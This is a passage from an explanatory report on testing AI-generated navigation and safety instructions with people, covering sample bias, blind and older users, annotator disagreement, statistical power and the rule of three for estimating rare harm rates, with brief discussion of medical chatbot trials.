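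Women made up 65 per cent of the laboratory group but played only 10 per cent of the web games. In the laboratory, women took longer than men to finish, which may partly explain why average times were longer there. They also gave different ratings on six measures. The effect of gender looks less dependable than the effect of language. Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues report in *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* that in the second contest, with 1,825 games and seven systems, English again affected success, but gender had no significant effect on success or completion time. Younger players were faster but no more likely to succeed.

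### Missing answers from people who failed

After each game, players could rate the system's overall quality from 1 to 7 in a questionnaire. In the easiest building, 93 per cent of web players who found the trophy answered this question, compared with 48 per cent of those who lost and 16 per cent of those who gave up. Among players who answered, those who lost or gave up also gave much lower ratings (3.4 and 3.3, against 4.9 from the winners).

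The average of all the answers is about 4.6. It would have been about 4.3 if everybody had answered and those who didn't had given the same ratings, on average, as others with the same result. Koller and colleagues avoided this distortion by comparing ratings from successful games only. That made the two experiments comparable, but it excluded the opinions of everyone whose game was unsuccessful. A survey of a navigation app's users would probably have the same problem, since someone who has just fallen on a staircase is unlikely to rate the app.

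Abandoned games are another form of missing data. Players gave up in 15 per cent of the web games in that building, but nobody gave up in the laboratory because the researchers had asked them not to. Counting the abandoned games as failures lowers the overall web success rate from 71 to 61 per cent. It would be useful for safety to know where and why people gave up, since giving up at the front desk is very different from giving up halfway down a service corridor.

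Koller and colleagues argue that web samples are better in some ways than laboratory ones, because someone at home who can quit a frustrating game is in a more natural situation than a student who has been told to carry on. They add that every sample is skewed, and that tests with university-educated native speakers will make systems look too good. They argue that a large web sample at least lets researchers detect a skew and deal with it.

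This is a good argument for preferring the web to a campus, but the web players don't represent any particular group of users. They volunteered for a computer game, and men played 80 per cent of the games. Researchers can correct only for traits they asked about and people reported truthfully. The first contest's analysis covered gender, age, computer expertise and English, but not eyesight or sense of direction.

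### Reweighting by user group

If researchers know how well each group does, they can estimate the success rate for a different mix of people. The expected rate is

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of eventual users who belong to group i, and rᵢ is the success rate of the participants from that group.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of proficient readers reach the goal but only 65 per cent of other readers do. If 93 per cent of the pool is proficient, as in the GIVE laboratory, the expected success rate is 0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.65, or about 88 per cent. If 62 per cent is proficient, as on the web, the rate is about 81 per cent. The instructions are identical, so the difference comes entirely from recruitment. In a hospital where half the visitors are proficient readers, the rate would be about 78 per cent.

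The mix of people can also change which system wins. Suppose, again with invented figures, that system A succeeds with 95 per cent of proficient readers and 55 per cent of the others, while system B succeeds with 88 and 75 per cent. A wins by 92 per cent to 87 when 93 per cent of readers are proficient, but B wins by 83 to 80 when 62 per cent are. The ranking changes when the proficient share falls below about 74 per cent.

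The first GIVE contest suggests that this could happen with real systems. Players with only basic English succeeded less often than other players with the Austin, Madrid and Warm-Cold systems, but Byron and colleagues found no significant difference for Union and Twente. When they removed the players with the weakest English, language no longer affected success with any system, so a study that recruited only fluent readers would have missed the effect. The removed group was probably small, because over 90 per cent of the players who rated their English chose "good" or better.

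Reweighting assumes that the participants from a group resemble the users from that group. A Chinese student who reads a technology blog and an elderly visitor who speaks little English may both describe their English as "basic", but they could have very different success rates. Reweighting can also give a few participants a lot of influence. If six of 91 participants are less proficient readers, each participant's result shifts that group's success rate by 17 points and the estimate for the hospital by 8. Splitting people by several traits soon leaves few people in each group. Three levels of English, three age bands and two levels of eyesight make 18 groups, or about five people each in a sample of 91.

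If a group has no participants, researchers have no success rate for it to put into the formula. They could drop the group and rescale the other shares, but that assumes its members succeed as often as everyone else. Without that assumption, they can only set limits on the overall rate, as with the conditions that a simulator leaves out. If 5 per cent of users are blind but none were tested, and 85 per cent of the others reach the goal, the overall rate lies between 80.8 and 85.8 per cent.

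That range is narrow, but it includes the possibility that the agent fails every blind user. Averages can also hide harm. If 2 per cent of journeys by blind users end in a harm event, compared with 0.1 per cent of other journeys, the overall rate is just under 0.2 per cent. A developer who wants to know whether the agent is safe for blind people therefore needs a separate result for them.

### Blind and low-vision followers

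The standard navigation test excludes blind people because followers have to look at photographs. It also rewards instructions that would be useless to them. "Walk past the couch and stop by the window" may be accurate, but a blind follower has no way to notice the window. *Audo-Sight* (2026), which describes an assistant tested with eight legally blind people, points out that advice such as following the signs relies on sight.

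Meeting some of blind followers' needs would not improve an agent's score on the standard test. *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (2026) presents a benchmark, developed with blind people and mobility guides, that includes directing the user to walk alongside buildings and keeping silent at intersections. An agent cannot earn credit for well-timed silence under a text-overlap score.

*VLAN* (2026) suggests how large the difference between groups could be. It tests AI models that write route guidance for three simulated users: a generic walker, a blind person and a wheelchair user. Llama-3.2-11B, a fairly small model, had success rates of 55.8, 18.3 and 7.5 per cent respectively. A developer who tested only the generic walker would not have found this gap, though it may be quite different for real people with a newer agent.

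Most developers of navigation aids for blind people do not seem to test them with blind people. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) found that only 16 of 85 papers included anyone with a visual impairment in their studies. Another five ran studies only with sighted or blindfolded people. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) found confirmed blind or low-vision participants in tests of only five of 22 navigation systems. Those five tests had 82 participants in total, including 21 blindfolded sighted people, and the median test had 12. Zandi and colleagues searched for the tests by keyword, so they may have missed some.

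*Navigation Framework for Blind and Visually Impaired Persons based on Sensor Fusion* (2025) reports one of the five tests. Half of the ten testers wore blindfolds, and the researchers treated them as blind.

Sighted volunteers are easier to find than blind ones, and a blindfold removes visual information, but they have little practice using a cane or judging traffic by ear. *Multimodal Navigation and Virtual Companion System* reports that sighted people wearing its device took about 8 minutes to walk a fixed route with a cane and about 7 without one. This result could mislead a developer into thinking that users don't need a cane. The system's developers warn that it does not apply to people with visual impairments. The sighted testers could judge their surroundings without the cane, so it mostly slowed them down.

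Some evidence supports using stand-ins. In *Navigation Using Sensory Substitution in Real and Virtual Mazes*, blind people and blindfolded sighted people learned to find their way through a maze with the EyeCane, a device that reports the distance to objects, and did about equally well. But everyone was learning a new device in an artificial place with no traffic, so the blind participants' experience probably helped them less than it would on a street.

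Using blindfolded sighted people as stand-ins can overestimate or underestimate how well blind people would follow a route, so no single correction factor would fix the error. *How path integration abilities of blind people change in different exploration conditions* cites research in which people who had been blind from an early age were worse than sighted people at path integration, the ability to keep track of one's position from one's own movements. Stand-ins could therefore do too well on a route with many turns, but too badly on one that requires skilful cane use.

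Trials with blind participants are possible, even on real streets. In *InSight*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 21 people with visual impairments walk three unfamiliar routes of about 300 metres, each with five turns and two crossings with traffic lights. Participants used Apple Maps on one route and two versions of InSight, a phone app that announces turns and nearby objects, on the others. With the better version, 18 of the 21 people (86 per cent) finished within 5 metres of the destination. Both versions did better than Apple Maps.

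Each system had its own route, which weakens the comparison. Zheng and colleagues did this so that nobody could learn a route with one system and repeat it with another, and they matched the routes for length and complexity. But if one street was noisier or had worse satellite reception than another, the effect on the results would look like a difference between the systems.

They also recorded collisions, wrong turns and requests for help, which most navigation tests leave out. A safety guard walked beside each participant and stepped in only when there was physical danger. These interventions did not count as requests for help and were not one of the six performance measures, although they may have been the trial's closest equivalent to a count of near misses.

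An earlier walk for the same project shows what sighted followers would miss. Zheng and colleagues accompanied a blind man as he walked about 500 metres using BlindSquare, an existing navigation app. He bumped into a parked e-scooter that his cane had missed and nearly fell, and the researchers had to help him. A sighted person would have walked around the scooter, and the researchers might never have learned it was a hazard.

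The participants in a trial can be blind and still not represent most blind users. Zandi and colleagues note that most blind and low-vision people are older, but nobody in the InSight trial was over 49, and only three of the 21 participants were blind by the study's definition. The nine people who tested a guide robot in *Navigation beyond Wayfinding* (2026) were closer to the typical age, at 50 to 75. Experience also matters. In the street trial of *StreetNav* (2023), five of the eight participants were at least moderately experienced with navigation aids, and a beginner might have struggled more.

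Sighted stand-ins are useful for finding obvious faults before a blind person takes a risk. In *GuideNav* (2025), a study of another guide robot, a blindfolded guide dog trainer walked a standard training course with the robot while a second trainer assessed the result. The blindfolded trainer knew what to look for but did not replace the intended users, and three blind or low-vision guide dog users also took part in a field study.

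Sighted raters may also be adequate for judging some kinds of text. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), sighted crowdworkers' ratings of picture descriptions correlated with those of blind and low-vision people on every question. But the descriptions accompanied Wikipedia articles, so a bad one could not put anyone in physical danger. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) uses simulated blind users to score about 4,000 responses. The work began with a study of users' needs, but the scores would still need to be checked against blind people's own judgements, especially as simulated shoppers have proved less accurate for some dialects than for others.

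### Older people, poor navigators and people under stress

Age is easy to record, and recruiting older people mostly takes time and money. It would be a mistake to rely on the GIVE result that age did not affect success, because few frail people are likely to play an online treasure hunt, and because an older person may reach the goal as often as a younger one but face a higher risk of falling on the way.

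People with a weak sense of direction are harder to recruit because they don't belong to any demographic category, and a quality-control route like HEAR's may exclude those who take part. Researchers could give everyone a short test of spatial ability before the study, keep the low scorers, and report their success rate separately. To detect carelessness, they could use a task that requires no navigation, such as copying a word from the screen.

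Recruitment alone can't account for stress, because anyone can be stressed. The same person may follow an instruction well on a quiet afternoon and badly on the way to an emergency department. A study could reproduce part of this effect with a mild deadline or a second task, such as listening for a name. Nobody could ethically reproduce the rest, so the developer has to learn about it from supervised use in places where people are already under pressure.

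### Who decides what counts as an error

Annotators also label errors, and those labels determine how good an error detector appears to be. In *Hallucination Detection for Grounded Instruction Generation* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2023), a forerunner of HEAR, two of the authors were the annotators. They went through instructions for 75 test routes and 20 development routes, decided which direction words and nouns were hallucinations, and agreed on the final labels. This gave them 632 labelled words for testing and 209 for choosing the detector's settings.

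It makes sense for the authors to do the labelling themselves, because they know the definition of a hallucination and are likely to take more care than someone who earns a few cents per label. Labelling ten instructions took 30 minutes on average, and the authors estimated that paying crowdworkers to label the roughly 12,000 instructions in the training data would cost about $9,000.

Cost is much less of an obstacle for the test data. At the same speed and wage of $15 an hour, one outside annotator could have labelled all 95 test and development instructions in under five hours, for about $70. Comparing those labels with the authors' would have shown how much the labels depend on personal judgement. Agreement reached through discussion can't show this, because it leaves only one label for each word.

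Some labels require judgement. In one of the paper's examples, the route bears slightly left but looks straight from where the follower is standing. Readers might disagree about whether "walk down the hallway" is an error there. The detector's scores depend on so few words that such disagreements could matter. The reported rates are consistent with 92 hallucinated words in the test set, of which the detector found 44, with 60 false alarms. The best competing detector found 37, with 62 false alarms. If outside annotators disagreed with the labels on a dozen words, the detector's lead could shrink considerably, or grow.

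Like VTInstructor's raters, the labellers saw the correct route, so they could easily overlook an ambiguous phrase. A better test for user safety would also mark the words where followers went wrong. The researchers could then check whether the detector finds the errors that mislead people.

### Disagreement about what is safe

Whether an instruction is safe enough is partly a matter of opinion, unlike a factual question such as whether a door is on the left. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied how people differ when they judge the safety of chatbot conversations. They recruited 123 people in the United States from a range of age and ethnic groups and removed 19 for poor-quality work. The other 104 all judged the same 350 conversations, answering questions about several kinds of harm, including dangerous content, bias and misinformation. A person's rating counted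 as "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of these questions.

The majority of the raters and a trust-and-safety expert disagreed about 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4 per cent only the majority did. A developer who relied on a majority vote would therefore have passed about 105 conversations that the expert would have stopped. The expert was not necessarily right. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, and the researchers had selected a balance of safe and unsafe examples, so disagreement would probably be less common in everyday use.

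Later work suggests that which groups of raters differ most depends on the material they rate. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses two sets of ratings. One groups the raters of AI-generated images by ethnicity, age and gender. In the other, which scores the toxicity of text, religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares diverse raters of images with automatic safety filters, and finds that the raters more often gave high scores to the sexual violations that one of the filters had flagged. A developer can't simply reuse one study's list of demographic groups in another. For instructions about physical tasks, mobility, eyesight and experience with the task probably matter more than religion.

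Annotators may also disagree about a physical instruction because it is more dangerous for some of them than for others. Suppose that 100 people rate the instruction "Take the back stairs to the car park", and the four who walk with a stick call it unsafe while the other 96 call it safe. A majority vote records the instruction as safe, even though all 100 may be right about their own risk. The developer should keep the ratings separate and either ask users whether they can manage stairs or offer another route. Four careless raters would produce the same count, so an expert in falls could help to decide which minority objections to follow up.

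### Annotators who use a chatbot

A web participant in 2009 was almost certainly doing the task without an AI model's help. Today, a paid annotator can paste the instructions into a chatbot and copy its rating, and an automated account can do the same. The researchers would then report a language model's opinion as a human one. Their data would have all the weaknesses of software substitutes, and nobody would know which model had answered or how often.

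Common quality checks don't reliably catch annotators who use language models. The DICES team removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but a model can vary its answers and its operator can make it wait. A model can also easily answer reading-comprehension questions. High agreement among annotators becomes less reassuring too, since people may agree only because they consulted the same chatbot.

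Participants would find it harder to have an AI follow an instruction in a simulator than to have it rate the instruction, because following requires looking around and moving. But they could still give a chatbot a screenshot and ask which way to go, or use an AI agent that operates web pages itself. The success rate would then probably be a poor measure of how well people follow the instructions. It could be too high if the model reads the instruction more carefully than a person would, or too low if it misinterprets the images.

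Banning all help would not always make the study more realistic. A visitor who reads little English might well use a phone to translate the directions, so a study of how such visitors manage should let participants do the same. The researchers should ask participants whether they had this help, make clear that an honest answer will not affect payment, and report the results with and without it.

The most dependable check for undisclosed AI help is to repeat part of the study under supervision, much as the GIVE researchers did for other reasons. A few dozen people could follow the same instructions on the same screens with a researcher in the room. If their results differ from the web group's by more than language, age and chance can explain, AI help is one possible cause, and the developer should not treat the web results as human data until someone has investigated the difference.

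## How much a small sample can show about success and harm

Before attributing a gap between two groups to language, age or a chatbot, a developer needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. That depends on the number of attempts and on how many different people and routes they come from. The number of attempts needed also depends on the question. A few hundred may be enough to show that system B gets more people to the goal than system A, but showing that B's harm rate is low enough for release can take tens of thousands, because harm events are much rarer than failures.

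### The uncertainty in HEAR's gain

In the HEAR trial, followers reached the goal in 62 of 90 attempts with the plain instructions and in 70 of 90 with highlights and suggestions. Suppose for now that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the result of another. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one repeat of the trial to the next, is

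√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of attempts per system. For HEAR this comes to 6.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference of 8.9 points, so it runs from about −4 to 22. (If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true difference.) HEAR may have raised the success rate by 20 points, or slightly lowered it.

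The other results are just as imprecise. The interval for the 2-metre reduction in navigation error runs from −0.7 to 4.7 metres. The interval for the extra presses of the Check button runs from −0.2 to 2.6, so even the added persistence could be due to chance.

The error bars in the chart by Zhao and colleagues show 85 per cent intervals, with margins of 7.1 points for the plain instructions and 6.3 for HEAR. At 95 per cent the margins would be 9.6 and 8.6 points. A good reason to use 85 per cent intervals is that if two groups are about the same size and their intervals don't overlap, the difference between them is roughly significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Here the intervals do overlap. A reader who mistakes the bars for 95 per cent intervals will think each success rate is more precise than it is.

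The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. If HEAR's true gain were exactly 8.9 points, a trial with 90 attempts per system would detect it only about 27 per cent of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which requires

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

or about 385 attempts per system. The number is very sensitive to the size of the gain. A true gain of 15 points would need about 120 attempts per system, and one of 5 points about 1,280. Both gains lie well inside HEAR's interval, so the trial is also a poor guide to how large the next one should be.

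Testing several versions at once requires even more attempts. Zhao and colleagues compared four versions with the plain instructions on three measures. If no version made any difference, twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The researchers therefore also marked which results passed a stricter threshold of 0.4 per cent. Detecting a gain of 8.9 points at that threshold would take about 670 attempts per system.

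Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 90 attempts per system, an observed gain must be about 13 points or more to be significant. If the true gain is 8.9 points, any significant gain will overstate it by at least 40 per cent. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes the same problem in research on how people combine sight and sound.

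### Power in other human evaluations

Studies in which people judge language systems commonly have too little statistical power. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at studies in which people choose the better of two systems' answers. If people prefer one system with probability ½ + δ, a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments to have 90 per cent power, or roughly 1,050 for a preference of 55 to 45.

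Lee then examined 34 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers to their own questions. Each pair had at least 200 judgments. In six pairs the preference was no stronger than 60 to 40, and a typical one of these would have needed about 500 judgments. Lee concludes that a comparison is often inconclusive because it has too few judgments, and that an inconclusive result is not evidence that the systems are equally good. Likewise, the HEAR trial did not establish the gain, but that doesn't show that HEAR is useless.

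He advises running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and calculating the required number from the result. In his example, 56 per cent of 50 people prefer one system, which implies that about 730 judgments are needed. That estimate is less reliable than it seems, because the 95 per cent interval for the pilot runs from about 42 to 70 per cent. If the true preference rate were 70 per cent, 66 judgments would be enough. It is safer to base the number on the smallest difference that would change the decision, and to use the pilot mainly to find faults in the procedure.

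Studies with expert raters are especially likely to collect few judgments, because experts cost more. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which presents a way to score whether two sentences have the same legal meaning, used five expert evaluators. It reports a power of 0.33 for the comparison between its two best scoring methods. This means that if the two methods differed by as much as assumed, the study would miss the difference about two times in three.

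### Attempts that are not independent

Five people followed each HEAR instruction in each condition. If an instruction says "left" where the route goes right, it will mislead several of them, so the fifth follower adds less information than the first. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of attempts per route and r is the correlation between attempts on the same route. An r of 0 means that two attempts on one route are no more alike than two on different routes, and an r of 1 means that they always have the same result. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

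With m = 5 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 90 attempts count as 50 independent ones. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and Zhao and colleagues could calculate the real value from their records. If r is 0.2, attempts on the same 18 routes can never count as more than 18/0.2, or 90, independent attempts, however many people walk them.

These figures apply to the success rate of a single system. A comparison between two conditions is much more precise because all five conditions used the same routes. A route with six identical doors is hard with or without highlights, and this shared difficulty cancels out when researchers subtract one success rate from the other. The gain from highlighting still varies between routes, for instance because HEAR highlights the right phrase on one route and the wrong one on the next. If s is the part of r that comes from shared difficulty, the design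 effect for the comparison is 1 + (m − 1)r − ms. The table applies this formula to HEAR, again with r = 0.2.

| Share of the route effect common to both systems | Design effect | 90 attempts count as | 95% interval for HEAR's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 113 | −3 to 20 |
| Half | 1.3 | 69 | −6 to 24 |
| None | 1.8 | 50 | −8 to 26 |

In the best case, the shared routes make the comparison more precise than 90 independent attempts per system would. The interval includes zero in all three cases, so HEAR's gain is in doubt whichever value of s is used.

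Even a tiny correlation can matter if all the attempts share something. Suppose a developer tests an agent in one hospital, where the correlation between any two attempts is only 0.01 because they share the same signs and corridors. As evidence about hospitals in general, even a million attempts can never count as more than 100 independent ones. Lee calculates an extreme case in which all judgments form a single group with a correlation of 0.001, and no number of judgments would be enough to reliably detect a preference of 55 to 45.

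### Routes as a sample

More followers on the same 18 routes would give a more precise result for those routes, but a developer wants to know about routes that nobody has tested. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a similar mistake, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested people on a handful of words and checked statistically whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words.

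Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the words as a sample gave false alarms at least ten times as often as intended. At the usual 5 per cent level, that is at least half of the experiments with no real effect.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a brain-imaging paper, points out that most researchers would hesitate to compare five very different people in one condition with five in another, yet many make the same kind of comparison with pictures or words. Field biologists who play recorded calls to monkeys face the same problem. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, an experiment that plays two recordings to 40 animals supports conclusions about only those two recordings, and one that tests a single animal 20 times has a sample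 size of 1.

In seminar slides on the debate after Clark, Schuurman (2011) reports the argument that carefully matching the items in each condition, or rotating them between conditions, removes much of the bias. Using identical routes for every system is the strictest form of matching, but it doesn't make 18 routes representative of all routes, and the gain may vary from one route to another.

The separate contributions of people and routes can be put in one formula. Let a be the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between followers, and b the share that comes from differences between routes. If P followers and R routes share n attempts evenly, the equivalent number of independent attempts N for one system is given by

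1/N = a/P + b/R + (1 − a − b)/n.

HEAR's 450 test attempts work out to 75 sessions, at six attempts per session excluding the quality-control task. If each session used a single version, there were 15 followers per condition. The table starts from 15 followers per condition and assumes a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

| Followers | Routes | Attempts | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18 | 90 | 39 |
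| 15 | 45 | 90 | 53 |
| 30 | 18 | 180 | 55 |
| 15 | 36 | 180 | 62 |
| 30 | 36 | 180 | 78 |

Zhao and colleagues had 75 test routes with hand-marked errors and used 18 of them, because they preferred more followers per route to more routes. Several followers per instruction are necessary to tell whether a particular instruction is bad, since a single failure may only mean that somebody wasn't paying attention. But with so few attempts, this was an inefficient way to estimate an average over future routes. Spreading the same 90 attempts over 45 routes would have improved that estimate almost as much as doubling the number of followers.

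Adding routes can't fully replace adding people. In the calculations on sight and sound, a study of one typical group difference needed 450 people with one stimulus, 300 with two and 205 with 16. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 stimuli. Reaction-time effects are often tiny, so 1,600 is not a target for navigation studies, but equal numbers of people and routes are a sensible starting point.

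### Machine and human instructions in 2016

An earlier trial shows how much a result can depend on a few routes. In *Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation*, Daniele, Bansal and Walter (2016) had 42 people follow instructions for 50 paths through three virtual buildings. People wrote half of the instructions and a program generated the rest. Followers made 227 runs with human instructions and 214 with generated ones, and reached the destination 4 per cent more often with the generated ones. The researchers conclude that people can follow the generated instructions as accurately as human ones.

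The paper gives no interval for this difference. If the 4 per cent means percentage points and the runs were independent, the 95 per cent margin is at most about 9 points. The generated instructions could therefore have been anywhere from about 5 points worse to 13 points better.

Daniele and colleagues describe two of the paths in detail. On each, all five followers with the human instruction failed and all five with the generated one succeeded. On one path the cause was an ambiguous human phrase, "fish walled areas", which fitted most of the nearby hallways. If these 20 runs are among the 441, as they seem to be, leaving them out removes the generated instructions' whole 4-point lead. A different draw of 50 paths could therefore easily have put the human instructions ahead, although leaving out these two is not a fair way to estimate the difference, since the researchers presumably picked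 them because they were striking. The researchers also did not correct errors in the human instructions, including cases where the writer had confused left and right.

In the same trial, followers rated 72 per cent of the generated instructions "easy" or "very easy" to follow, compared with 52 per cent of the human ones. If the runs are again treated as independent, the interval for that difference is about 11 to 29 points. The trial was therefore large enough to show that the generated instructions probably seemed easier, but not whether they got more people to the right place.

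### What a record without harm can show

A trial in which nobody gets hurt does not show that the harm rate is zero. Let p be the probability of a harm event in one attempt. The probability that n independent attempts all end without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit for p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If the true harm rate were above 3/n, the chance of observing no harm would be less than 5 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their keyhole operations.

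| Attempts, none with harm | 95% upper limit for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3%, or 1 in 30 |
| 450 | 0.7%, or 1 in 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows match the sample sizes of one HEAR condition and of all five combined. They are only illustrations, because neither Zhao and colleagues nor Daniele and colleagues recorded harm. Even if the HEAR trial had taken place in real buildings without an injury, the true rate could still have been one injury in every 30 walks.

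Independence matters even more for harm than for success, because hazards belong to places. If one route in 20 includes a dangerous staircase, 18 randomly chosen routes have a 40 per cent chance of including none. The followers on those routes would then all stay safe, and adding more of them would not reveal the problem. With routes as the unit, a clean record on 18 of them leaves it possible that 15 per cent of all routes are dangerous. (For samples below about 30, the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is better than 3/n.)

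The rule also assumes that observers notice every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If observers notice only half of all harm events, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. For example, the records of a trial that ended at the door will not include a follower who sees a doctor the next day about a sore ankle.

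According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can also be applied to subgroups in drug safety. If 12 wheelchair users complete a trial unharmed, the upper limit on their rate of harm is 22 per cent, however many other people took part. The true rate may be far lower, but 12 people are too few to show that, so the figure is not evidence that the agent is dangerous for wheelchair users.

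Running 30,000 attempts on a screen would be affordable. Daniele and colleagues paid 15 cents for a run of about 40 seconds, so 30,000 runs would cost $4,500. In a real building, where harm can occur, 30,000 ten-minute walks would take 5,000 hours, plus the observers' time.

A developer should also plan for the possibility that a harm event will occur during testing. If the true harm rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the developer wants to demonstrate, there is only a 22 per cent chance that 30,000 attempts will produce no harm events. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74 per cent. After a single event, the developer would need about 47,000 attempts in total to support the same limit. Comparing the harm rates of two systems requires even more attempts. To show with 80 per cent power that a new agent has halved the rate from 2 to 1 in 10,000, a trial would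 need about 235,000 attempts with each system.

### Learning more from fewer people

Near misses are more common than injuries, so a smaller trial can measure them. Suppose 900 walks produce nine near misses, and accident records suggest one injury for every 100 near misses. The estimated injury rate is 1 in 10,000, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.9 in 10,000 from the small count alone. This estimate depends on that ratio holding for the new agent and building. If the agent's errors lead people towards vehicles and the accident records are mostly about stumbles, the real ratio could be one injury for every 10 near misses. A new agent might also prevent many harmless stumbles without preventing any serious falls, and would look safer than it is.

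Another way to reduce the number of attempts is to test mainly on hazardous routes. Suppose 2 per cent of real walks pass a hazard, and harm occurs only on those walks. If 600 attempts on hazardous routes produce no harm event, the upper limit is 0.5 per cent for those routes and 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000, for all walks. With randomly chosen walks, the same limit would take 30,000 attempts without harm. But the developer has to be right about both the 2 per cent and the absence of harm elsewhere. If 10 per cent of walks pass a hazard, the limit is 5 in 10,000, and if the list of hazards leaves out glass doors, the trial provides no information about them. Deliberately sending people past hazards also requires an observer who can stop them, and each intervention counts as a near miss.

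A Bayesian analysis adds information from outside the trial. The analyst starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, that describes what they believed about the harm rate beforehand, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray examinations. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's known rate. Bringing the limit down to the old rate would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

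The three statisticians instead start from a prior with an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95 per cent chance that the risk is below 0.75 per cent. They use a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which can be read as having already seen a events in a + b patients. After n further patients with no event, b becomes b + n. Their prior amounts to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 real patients gives an estimated risk of 0.022 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that it is below 0.11 per cent.

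That limit is about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure, though both come from the same data. Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to express no opinion also give different limits. One standard prior treats all risks from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and gives a limit of 1.8 per cent. Others put more weight close to 0 and 100 per cent, and can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes. Winkler and colleagues recommend choosing a prior that reflects what is known, and reporting the whole resulting distribution instead of a single cautious limit.

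This works well for the contrast agent because doctors have a long record of a similar product. Few developers of instruction-generating agents have anything comparable. The best substitute is probably the harm record of an earlier version used in the same kind of building, on the assumption that the new version fails in similar ways and about as often. A new language model could break that assumption if it wrote clearer directions but also started recommending shortcuts through service areas, which the old one never did. A developer who uses such a prior should therefore also report the limit calculated without it. If the agent is acceptable at 0.11 per cent but not at 1.8 per cent, the decision to release it depends on the two versions being similar, so the developer needs to test whether they are.

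## Trials of AI instructions in physical and medical tasks

Everyone in the HEAR trial followed AI-written instructions, so the results can't show whether people would have found their way just as well with a floor plan. Some trials in medicine and laboratory work have included a group that did the same task without AI. These trials can show whether a model's good test results carry over to the people who use it, and whether those people do better than they would have without it.

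### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. They released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers wrote ten scenarios with a group of doctors, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. Participants had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do, such as see a GP or call an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly Google.

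Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026) reports that when the researchers entered the scenarios themselves, the models identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. One of the researchers writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and was better at naming the condition.

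Models alone identified the condition about 60 points more often than people using them did, but chose the right action only 12 points more often, because the models were already poor at choosing the action. The action matters more for an agent that tells people what to do, since someone who calls an ambulance without knowing what is wrong has done the right thing. A developer who tested only whether the model recognised the condition would have seen a score of 95 per cent and missed its weakness in choosing the action.

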